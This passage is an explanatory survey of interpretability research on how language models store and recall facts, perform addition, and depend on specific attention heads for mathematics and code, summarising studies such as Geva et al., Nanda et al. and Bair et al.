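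Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the stored information reaches the end of the prompt. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 1,200 prompts each that the models completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which calls for "Apple". They describe recall in three steps:

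1. In the early and middle layers, MLPs enrich the state at the subject's last token with many of the subject's attributes.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in higher layers use that information to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject state.

Evidence for the order of events comes from attention knockout, which stops the last position from attending to chosen words across several adjacent layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

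To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the state at the last subject token and calculated the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, whereas the average of the subject's initial token vectors gave about 4% in GPT-2 XL. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.

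This measure counts words related to the subject, which do not all correspond to facts about it. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

For the third step, Geva and colleagues looked at what each attention layer added at the last position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer's output had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject state that the attention heads read from, so the heads did more than copy that state's top token.

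They also tested whether extraction depends on enrichment. They gave the later attention layers subject states from early in the run, before enrichment was complete, and the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Replacing the states of the other words with early versions had a weaker effect. Enrichment therefore helps extraction, but the heads still extracted many answers without most of it.

Part of the reason may be that attention heads also store some facts. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the top ten outputs that a single head's weights linked to one of the subject's tokens. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL. This is evidence against the view that only MLP layers store facts.

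### Several weak mechanisms whose sum gives the answer

In the three-step account, the relation determines which attribute the heads extract. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They split each head's direct effect on the logits according to the words that it attended to, which separated what the head drew from the subject and from the relation. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", four mechanisms contribute:

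- Subject heads attend to the Colosseum and raise its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLP layers at the last position also raise many countries.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then gains 4, while "Rome" and "Spain" each gain 2, although neither group of heads on its own could have picked out "Italy".

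The best evidence for this account is that subject heads raise the scores of attributes even when they are irrelevant to the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised the score of "basketball". Relation heads raised the scores of much the same attributes for every subject, and patching the main relation heads did not lower performance on average.

If this is right, a model that answers "Rome" when the prompt asks for a country may have retrieved plenty about the Colosseum, but the relation contributed too little to the answer. Chughtai and colleagues also point out that the study of the name circuit left out the equivalent contribution, because its measure, the logit difference, cancels out anything that raises the logits of all names equally.

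None of these mechanisms retrieves a subject from one of its attributes. This fits the one-way effect of ROME's edits and the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence on this point indirect. Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they kept any prompt for which the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. Preliminary results suggest that the relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

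### The gap between localization and editing

Meng and colleagues used tracing results averaged over many facts to choose which layer to edit. But the results vary by fact, and some facts have their largest effects at layers well outside the range usually edited. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, each fact should be easiest to edit at the layers where its own tracing effect is large.

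Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the tracing effect predicts edit success, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and then edited the facts with ROME at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

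One possible objection is that ROME's average scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues partly dealt with this by trying other measures of success, such as the effect on rewordings, and other editing methods, including fine-tuning with limited weight changes. They also tried other goals, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. Across these goals and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. It did best when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, an artificial task that closely resembles tracing.

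Hase and colleagues themselves defend tracing by saying that it answers a different question from editing. Tracing shows which states carry a fact during one run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can best control the answer. All layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. This would fit with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. But Hase and colleagues object that rearranging a transformer's layers usually does great damage, so it ought to matter where information enters.

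They also credit tracing with identifying the right token, since ROME works better on average at the last subject token than elsewhere. A fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence than this average.

These replies are enough to defend tracing as a description of how information flows. They don't justify treating edits as evidence of where a fact is stored, because an edit can succeed at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Some researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) did so for a two-layer model in a synthetic experiment, and edited the first MLP layer because it had the larger effect.

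### Where newly fine-tuned facts go

Developers often add facts to a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new text. The model might then retrieve a new fact while it processes the subject's name, or at the last position, just before it answers.

Activation patching is poorly suited to telling these apart, because replacing a state also deletes whatever earlier layers put there. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, instead ran the original model with the fine-tuned model's weights swapped in at chosen positions. They call this dynamic weight grafting, and they tested it on versions of Llama 3, Gemma, GPT-2 XL and Pythia. The new facts were about which actors had appeared together in invented films, and an answer counted as correct if the right token was among the top five.

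In all four models, using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last position recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two positions gave almost no correct answers.

Either place alone could also be enough for some facts. With the fine-tuned weights only at the last position, Gemma reached 53%, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. The original weights processed the actor's name in this test, so the state there could not have contained the new fact, and the model must have looked it up late. With the fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name, GPT-2 XL reached 28%. Fine-tuning therefore stores new facts in both places, though the late route was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the two older models. A late lookup could also help with questions that chain two facts, because the second lookup can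 start only after the first has finished.

Nief and colleagues then looked for the components responsible for the late route in Gemma and Llama 3. They compared models fine-tuned on both orders of each pair of actors with models fine-tuned on only one order. Most of the ability to answer in the other order came from MLP layers in the last quarter of the model, together with the matrices that turn the attention heads' results into outputs.

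This gives late MLPs a larger role than Geva, Bastings and colleagues found. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to grafting not deleting earlier computations. But they also studied newer models and newly learned facts, so both findings could be right. Heavy fine-tuning may also partly explain the strength of each separate route, because both became weaker when they trained the models more gently.

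Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses facts it already has. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model has to infer from the examples that the relation is nationality, then retrieve Curie's.

The theory covers a one-layer transformer whose MLP is a hand-built key-value memory that already stores every fact, with the activation function f(z) = z². Each possible pair of a subject and an answer has one neuron, whose key combines the subject with any relations that link the two and whose value is the answer. If the input contains the right subject and relation, the right answer's neuron has a dot product of 2 and contributes 2² = 4. Any wrong answer gets a total of 2, with 1 from a neuron that matches only the subject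 and 1 from a neuron that matches only the relation. The right answer therefore scores highest, but only if attention puts both the subject and the relation in the MLP's input.

Huang and colleagues kept this memory fixed and fine-tuned only part of the attention mechanism, training the model to name the relation before giving the answer. They proved that the number of examples the model needs to learn the task grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts. In their experiments, eight training sequences were often enough. The model learned to attend equally to the subject and the answer within each example, though the amount of attention varied between examples. The same pattern appeared when the MLP had learned its facts in pretraining.

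The intermediate step was essential in the theoretical setting. Without training to name the relation first, this restricted model could not exceed an accuracy of one-third, even though its weights held every answer. (Experiments with invented biographies have found facts that are stored but not extractable in trained models too.)

A one-layer model with a handmade memory is much simpler than Gemma or Llama 3, so the proof shows only what fine-tuning can do in principle. Still, it is a reason for caution when a model starts answering factual questions after a little fine-tuning, because the new training may have supplied the facts, as it did for the invented films, or may only have taught the model to retrieve facts its weights already held.

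## Adding numbers

A model could store "36 + 59 = 95" the way it stores which city a landmark is in. A large model has room for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. It could instead learn a procedure that also works for sums that weren't in its training data. Both methods would give the same answers on sums from training, so researchers have examined the internals of models to see which one they contain.

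### Addition on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right, so it can't have relied on memorized answers alone.

Its method is to turn each number into an angle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The number a then becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which gives the position of a clock hand turned through the angle wa. The network adds a and b in three steps:

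1. The embedding converts a and b into hand positions at a few frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two positions into one for a + b, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) and add up the results for all the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

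An ordinary 12-hour clock makes a smaller example. To add 9 and 5 at frequency 1, where each hour is 30°, the hands stand at 270° and 150°. The cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87, which is the position of a hand at 60°, or 2 o'clock. At frequency 5, each hour turns the hand by 150° instead. The scores of some possible answers are:

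| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With frequency 1 alone, 3 scores almost as high as the right answer, and the second frequency rules it out. The problem is worse modulo 113, where any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

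A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, which is the training penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Removing everything else from the logits lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. This evidence is unusually complete, because for most of the circuits that researchers have found in language models, nobody can write a formula for what the MLP layers compute.

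### The algorithm forms before accuracy jumps

The network reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs early, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for the algorithm in earlier versions. They measured the restricted loss by keeping only the five key frequencies in the logits. If this loss is low, the algorithm works on its own. They also measured the excluded loss by removing only those frequencies and testing the network on its training pairs. A low excluded loss means the network has memorised those pairs and can do without the algorithm.

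| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

So the algorithm developed over thousands of epochs in which the network's answers to new pairs hardly improved, presumably because the memorised answers dominated its output. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, then favoured the algorithm because it needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, the networks did not grok.

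Researchers can't use these measures to forecast a jump, because they learn the key frequencies only from the finished network. But the measures show that a model can store a working skill well before any test of its answers would reveal it.

### A bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with their other abilities. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four such models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They tested all four basic operations, but only with numbers that each model treats as a single token.

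Activation patching revealed a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the right answer's logit as a share of the highest logit. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough.

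Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each of these neurons fired for different pairs of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons fire when one of the inputs falls within a certain range, or when a number leaves a certain remainder on division, such as when the first number is even. Several of these rules together can find the answer, though none can alone. Suppose the layer 24 neuron fires along with two hypothetical neurons, one that favours results from 140 to 160 and one that favours results ending in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three. Chughtai and colleagues found that factual recall works in a similar way.

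An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of rule. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a match required only 60% overlap and the researchers wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons.

The removal experiments are better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts to which that type's rule applied, and by less on other prompts. They could also predict from the numbers in a prompt which neurons would matter for it. Removing those neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

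On average, the prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. But the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on the prompts it got wrong. Some neurons failed to fire in cases their rule should have covered.

The heuristics developed gradually in Pythia-6.9B, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. At each saved stage of training, the neurons that would survive into the final model already supplied an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. But the analysis began at step 23,000, the first saved stage at which the model was good at arithmetic, so it could have missed an earlier phase of memorisation.

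### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about three other models. They used all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, on which accuracy was 80.5% for GPT-J, 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B and 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

They started with how the models represent a single number. In GPT-J, the internal state for a number had a part that grew steadily with its size and parts that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They modelled the state as

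helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix fitted to the data. A straight line combined with a circle makes a helix, and this version has four circles, so nine numbers describe the whole shape. For 36, the period-10 hand stands six-tenths of the way round, as it does for 6 and 96, while the straight part distinguishes the three.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in a state for the right one. Patching in the real state raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer, and the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. The best nine-dimensional general-purpose summary raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by only 3.09. Helices fitted to numbers in a scrambled order had no effect. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on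 integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the models' representations of numbers probably contain more than the helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating clock hands, much as the network trained modulo 113 does. In GPT-J, the steps are:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for a + b.
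3. MLP layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The evidence for the order of events is good. The outputs of layers 14 to 18 looked more and more like the a + b helix, and mostly affected the answer through later layers. Neurons before layer 19 responded mainly to a and b separately, while later neurons responded mainly to a + b.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the layers perform the second step, the addition itself. They suspect that the layers use trigonometric identities. But a set of memorised rules could also produce a state on the a + b helix, so finding a state there does not show that rotation produced it. The a + b helix also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models.

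### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its models, computed a single sum. Using the method from *Circuit Tracing*, they trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP layers and followed the computation through it. This produced an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on one prompt.

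The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. On one path, features for "add something near 57" and "something near 36 plus something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to one for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

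When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced how it produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while training separately shaped how it adds. A model's account of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

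The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text with no explicit addition. For example, it helps the model complete a citation of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. The volume number ends in 6, and the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model is adding. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports related reuse in Llama, which applies base-10 addition to cyclic concepts.

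Sometimes a sum is only a step towards the answer. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9", but other features register that there is a multiplication to come, and the model answers 27. (Researchers have since traced multi-step sums in Claude models with the Jacobian lens.)

### Whether a sum of heuristics is an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues deny that language models add with a robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark claim to have found one. But both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and many of their findings are compatible. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that fires for sums ending in 5 a heuristic, and in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account the same neuron reads the period-10 component of the a + b helix. Likewise, a neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 could be reading the helix's linear component. Nikankin and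 colleagues accept that some heuristics rely on wave-like features.

A method can add up partial clues and still be an algorithm, as the network trained modulo 113 does with its five frequencies. It can also use memorised rules, just as schoolchildren who add in columns have memorised what 6 + 9 is. The last digit and rough size of a sum determine it exactly if the size estimate is off by less than 5. A table of 100 digit pairs and an estimate that accurate would therefore cover all 10,000 sums.

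It matters more whether the rules cover every case and whether the model combines them the same way each time. Some neurons in Llama 3 8B fail to fire when they should. A robust algorithm would not have such gaps, so they are evidence that the model does not meet these conditions.

The main disagreement is about how the model gets from two numbers to properties of their sum. It could apply one operation, such as a rotation, to every pair, or it could look up stored cases. Finding wave-like features in a model doesn't show which method it uses. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that, in models trained from scratch on addition, whether these features appear depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers and, if each answer is a single token, partly on the optimiser.

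A better experiment would remove the components that respond to 6 + 9. If the model looks up digit pairs, it should then fail on 26 + 39 but still solve 27 + 38, which has the same total. If it uses one rotation for all pairs, accuracy should fall about equally on both sums. Testing a language model on pairs it has never seen would also help, but that requires control over its training data. Nanda and colleagues had that control for their small network, but researchers rarely have it for a large one.

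Errors provide another clue, especially in models that write numbers one digit at a time. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so each digit has to include any carry from the columns to its right before those columns are written. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. Together they make 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds, so the hundreds column receives a carry of 1.

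Wen and colleagues propose that the model makes a noisy estimate of this continuous value and then rounds it down. A true value of 1.98 would then often produce a carry of 2 and a digit that is one too high. Errors would therefore be common near whole numbers and rare between them, which is what they found. This pattern suggests a shared estimate rather than many unrelated rules, though a rough-size path like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku might make similar mistakes. Probes could also read the right digit from the internal state that led the model to write a wrong one, so the model sometimes fails to use information it has computed.

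A model may add numbers in more than one way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that compact circuits and crude heuristics coexist in the same model, and that researchers should ask which handles a given task. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that rotation may be one of several methods a model uses for addition.

### Whether arithmetic and language use separate circuits

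People with severely impaired grammar can sometimes still do arithmetic, which suggests that the brain handles the two separately. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked for a similar division in five models: Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

The ten tasks had 500 pairs of prompts each. Two were calculations with three numbers, written in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") or in words. Three tested language: choosing "is" or "are", choosing "he" or "she", and naming the category of a word, such as "flower" for "roses". The other five fell between calculation and language, and included spelling out an expression without calculating it, picking the part of an expression to calculate first, finding the head word of a phrase, and solving word problems. Qwen3-8B scored at least 77% on every task except the word problems,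 where it scored 37%.

For each task, Kisako and colleagues scored the connections between components with EAP-IG and kept the top 2.5% as the circuit. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Overlap was generally low, but it was relatively high between calculations written in digits and those written in words. It was not relatively high between calculating an expression and spelling it out. The circuits therefore depend more on what the model has to do than on how the prompt looks.

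Low overlap could still hide a few important shared connections, so they also measured cross-task faithfulness. They ran the model on one task while keeping only the connections from another task's circuit intact, and gave every other connection its activation from an altered prompt. A score of 1 matches the whole model, and 0 is no better than the altered prompt. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

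| Circuit from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | "Is" or "are" | "He" or "she" | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| "Is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| "He" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Categories | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate. The top rows support this, because the arithmetic circuits are almost useless for language. The bottom rows give weaker support, because the language circuits recover 0.23 to 0.29 on sums in digits, over a third of what the arithmetic circuit achieves. The "he" or "she" circuit does about as well on sums as on choosing "is" or "are", even though that is another language task. Some connections may carry information that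 many tasks need. The separation is clearer in Gemma 2 2B, where the language circuits score below 0.1 on sums.

The results also depend on a single method for finding circuits, and Li and Subramani found that a different method can pick out very different components for the same task. Kisako and colleagues kept circuits and corrupted the rest, so they did not test whether a model can still handle grammar without its arithmetic circuit. (Other researchers have removed attention heads and found that mathematics scores fall.)

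To work out 6 + 2 * 5, a person has to see that the multiplication comes first. Picking out that first step is one of the intermediate tasks. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for this task scored only 0.24 on calculations, no better than the circuit for choosing "is" or "are". Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may handle several terms at once, perhaps with a bag of heuristics, instead of working through an expression step by step.

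## The attention heads that mathematics and code depend on

Adding two numbers is a narrow skill, but solving a school word problem also requires a model to interpret the text, choose the right operations and write out several steps. Activation patching is awkward for skills this broad, because it's hard to find pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they call for mathematics. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead removed attention heads and measured how far benchmark scores fell.

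### Finding heads by removing them in groups

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. A greedy search for the five that matter most to a benchmark would test the model without each head in turn, remove the most important one, and repeat this four more times. This would take about 5,120 runs of the benchmark.

Bair and colleagues switch off a different random set of heads in each run, then estimate every head's effect from all the runs together:

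y = Φx + ε

Here y lists the accuracy in each run, and x lists the unknown effects of removing each head. Φ is a table with a row for each run and a column for each head, containing 1 if the head was off and 0 if it was on. The noise term ε covers everything else. (The fitted equation also has a constant for the intact model's accuracy.)

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 80% with all its heads intact, 50% without heads A and B, 50% without A and C, and 80% without B and C. These scores fit an effect of −30 points for removing A and zero for removing B or C, even though no run removed A alone.

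With 100 runs and 1,024 unknown effects, many solutions fit equally well. Bair and colleagues choose among them with Lasso regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the effects. The penalty pushes most effects to exactly zero. According to compressed sensing theory, if only k of N heads matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k log(N/k) instead of N.

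For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 runs, each with about 2% of the heads switched off. That is roughly 50 times fewer runs than the greedy search, but only about ten times fewer than testing every head once and taking the five that hurt performance most when switched off, which works nearly as well. These counts exclude the runs needed to find good settings. Trying all nine combinations that Bair and colleagues recommend as a starting point would take 1,800 runs if no runs were reused.

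The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for the skill. If hundreds of heads each contributed a little, the regression would wrongly estimate most of their effects as zero.

The method also assumes additivity, meaning that the damage from removing several heads is about the sum of the damage from removing each one. This assumption fails for backup heads like those in GPT-2 small, whose importance shows only in runs that remove a head and its backup together. With 2% of heads turned off at random, a given pair is off together in 0.04% of runs, so 100 runs will probably not include that case. Bair and colleagues compared their method with ProxySPEX, which models interactions between heads. Removing the heads that each method found for mathematics did similar damage, but ProxySPEX searched only three layers.

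### What five heads can break

The mathematics benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the main programming benchmark was MBPP, which calls for short Python programs. For each skill, Bair and colleagues removed the top five heads and averaged the results over three repeats of the search:

| Model | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, without five heads | MBPP, intact | MBPP, without five heads |
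|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9% | 10.1% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7% | 24.8% | 46.2% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% | 37.8% | 58.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6% | 22.1% | 37.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8% | 22.5% | 36.0% | 0.0% |

The largest drop in the table is 60 percentage points, for mathematics in Qwen 2.5 7B. The average score on four general benchmarks fell by at most 3.7 points in these cases. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by only 6 points.

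In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the heads found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic benchmark by 60 points, so they are not specific to one dataset. In Llama 3.2 1B, disabling the five heads found with GSM8K barely changed arithmetic accuracy (from 51.7% to 49.7%), so "mathematics heads" seems too broad a name for them.

The general benchmarks are all multiple-choice, so they would not reveal damage to other kinds of multi-step writing. Removing heads can also have wider effects. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identified heads with three roles in logical deduction. Removing all three groups nearly eliminated reasoning ability, although the models still wrote in the format of a deduction. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, much more than removing the same proportion of heads at random.

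Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more heavily on a few heads. The table supports this only weakly, because a model with a higher score has more points to lose. Llama 3.2 1B lost 69% of its original GSM8K score, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 52%. Qwen 2.5 14B lost less than Qwen 2.5 7B, both in points and as a share of its original score. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) offers the opposite conjecture, that a larger model may compensate better for missing heads.

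### Universal heads

The search also found a few universal heads, which several tasks depend on. They were in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer. Removing one of them brought Llama 3.1 8B's scores on mathematics and code close to zero and lowered its score on the general benchmarks by 38 points, but hardly changed its swearing and rhyming.

The model also made a different kind of mistake. On word problems it often repeated one sentence of its working, and for every MBPP task it wrote the same function to test whether a number is prime. Bair and colleagues think universal heads support coherent text in general, and left them out of the lists for particular skills. This is reasonable, but it means the small effect on other benchmarks partly results from how they chose the heads.

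### Why a necessary head need not be a store

Bair and colleagues describe the task-specific heads as necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, they kept these heads and removed most of the others, and the model performed poorly. This shows that the five heads are not a self-contained circuit for mathematics, although the test is harsh, since almost any skill would suffer if most of a model's heads were missing.

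The attention heads that mathematics depends on may not store any mathematics. Most of the damage from removing them in Llama 3.1 8B comes from two heads, which lower the GSM8K score by 35 points when removed on their own. Nikankin and colleagues had already found both in their study of arithmetic, where one mostly attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Removing them could leave the MLP layers that calculate the answer intact but without the numbers they need.

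Removing a single attention head from Llama 3.2 3B lowers its MMLU score from 60.4% to 23.7%, about what guessing would give. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also fall to around chance, but scores on most other benchmarks barely change. One head is very unlikely to hold all the facts that these tests cover, and Bair and colleagues suggest that it handles the multiple-choice format instead. They found a similar head in Llama 3.2 1B but none in Llama 3.1 8B.

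Removing heads also reveals little about what the MLP layers contribute. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied cases where models gave a mathematical answer with the wrong sign. The strongest single head had less than 7% of the effect of removing the relevant MLP layers together. In a Qwen model, switching off all the attention heads in one late layer corrected none of the errors.

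### Removing heads to improve a skill

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for up to three heads whose removal would improve a model. An improvement would show that training doesn't give every head a useful role in every task. They tested removing each head alone, took the ten most promising, and tried every combination of up to three. They then tested the best combination on new examples.

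Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, had the largest gain, from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic. In Llama 3.2 3B, arithmetic rose from 68.0% to 74.3% and MBPP from 47.8% to 53.0%. Most of the other gains were about 2 points or less. SmolLM3's gain on MBPP was 8 problems out of 500, which could easily be luck. Nguyen and colleagues say they have not established how much the choice of heads depends on the examples used in the search.

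To explain how training could produce a harmful head, they built a toy model with three heads and two tasks. The inputs U, V and W are each randomly 1 or −1:

- Task A gives the model (U, V, 0), and the right answer is bV.
- Task B gives the model (U, 0, W), and the right answer is aU + cW.

The model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results. Task A needs a coefficient of 0 for U, while task B needs a coefficient of a. Training on both tasks equally produces a coefficient of a/2. If a = 2, the coefficient is 1 and the average squared error is 1 on each task.

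Each coefficient is the sum of contributions from the three heads. Many ways of dividing it would give the same answers, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random starting weights concentrates each coefficient almost entirely in one head. Roughly, this is because a head's contribution is a product of several weights, so a larger contribution also grows faster. Each coefficient is equally likely to end up in any of the heads, so the probability that the head for U handles neither V nor W is (2/3)² = 4/9.

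Removing that head changes U's coefficient to 0. The error on task B rises from 1 to 4, but the error on task A falls from 1 to 0, even though training had found the best possible compromise between the two tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this explains the gains in real models. The toy model cannot adjust U's coefficient to the task, even though the position of the zero shows which task it has been given. A language model can usually distinguish arithmetic from programming, so it may require a smaller compromise between them. If conflict between tasks explains the gain in SmolLM3, removing the same heads should make the model worse at some other task.

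### Grafted weights and shared channels

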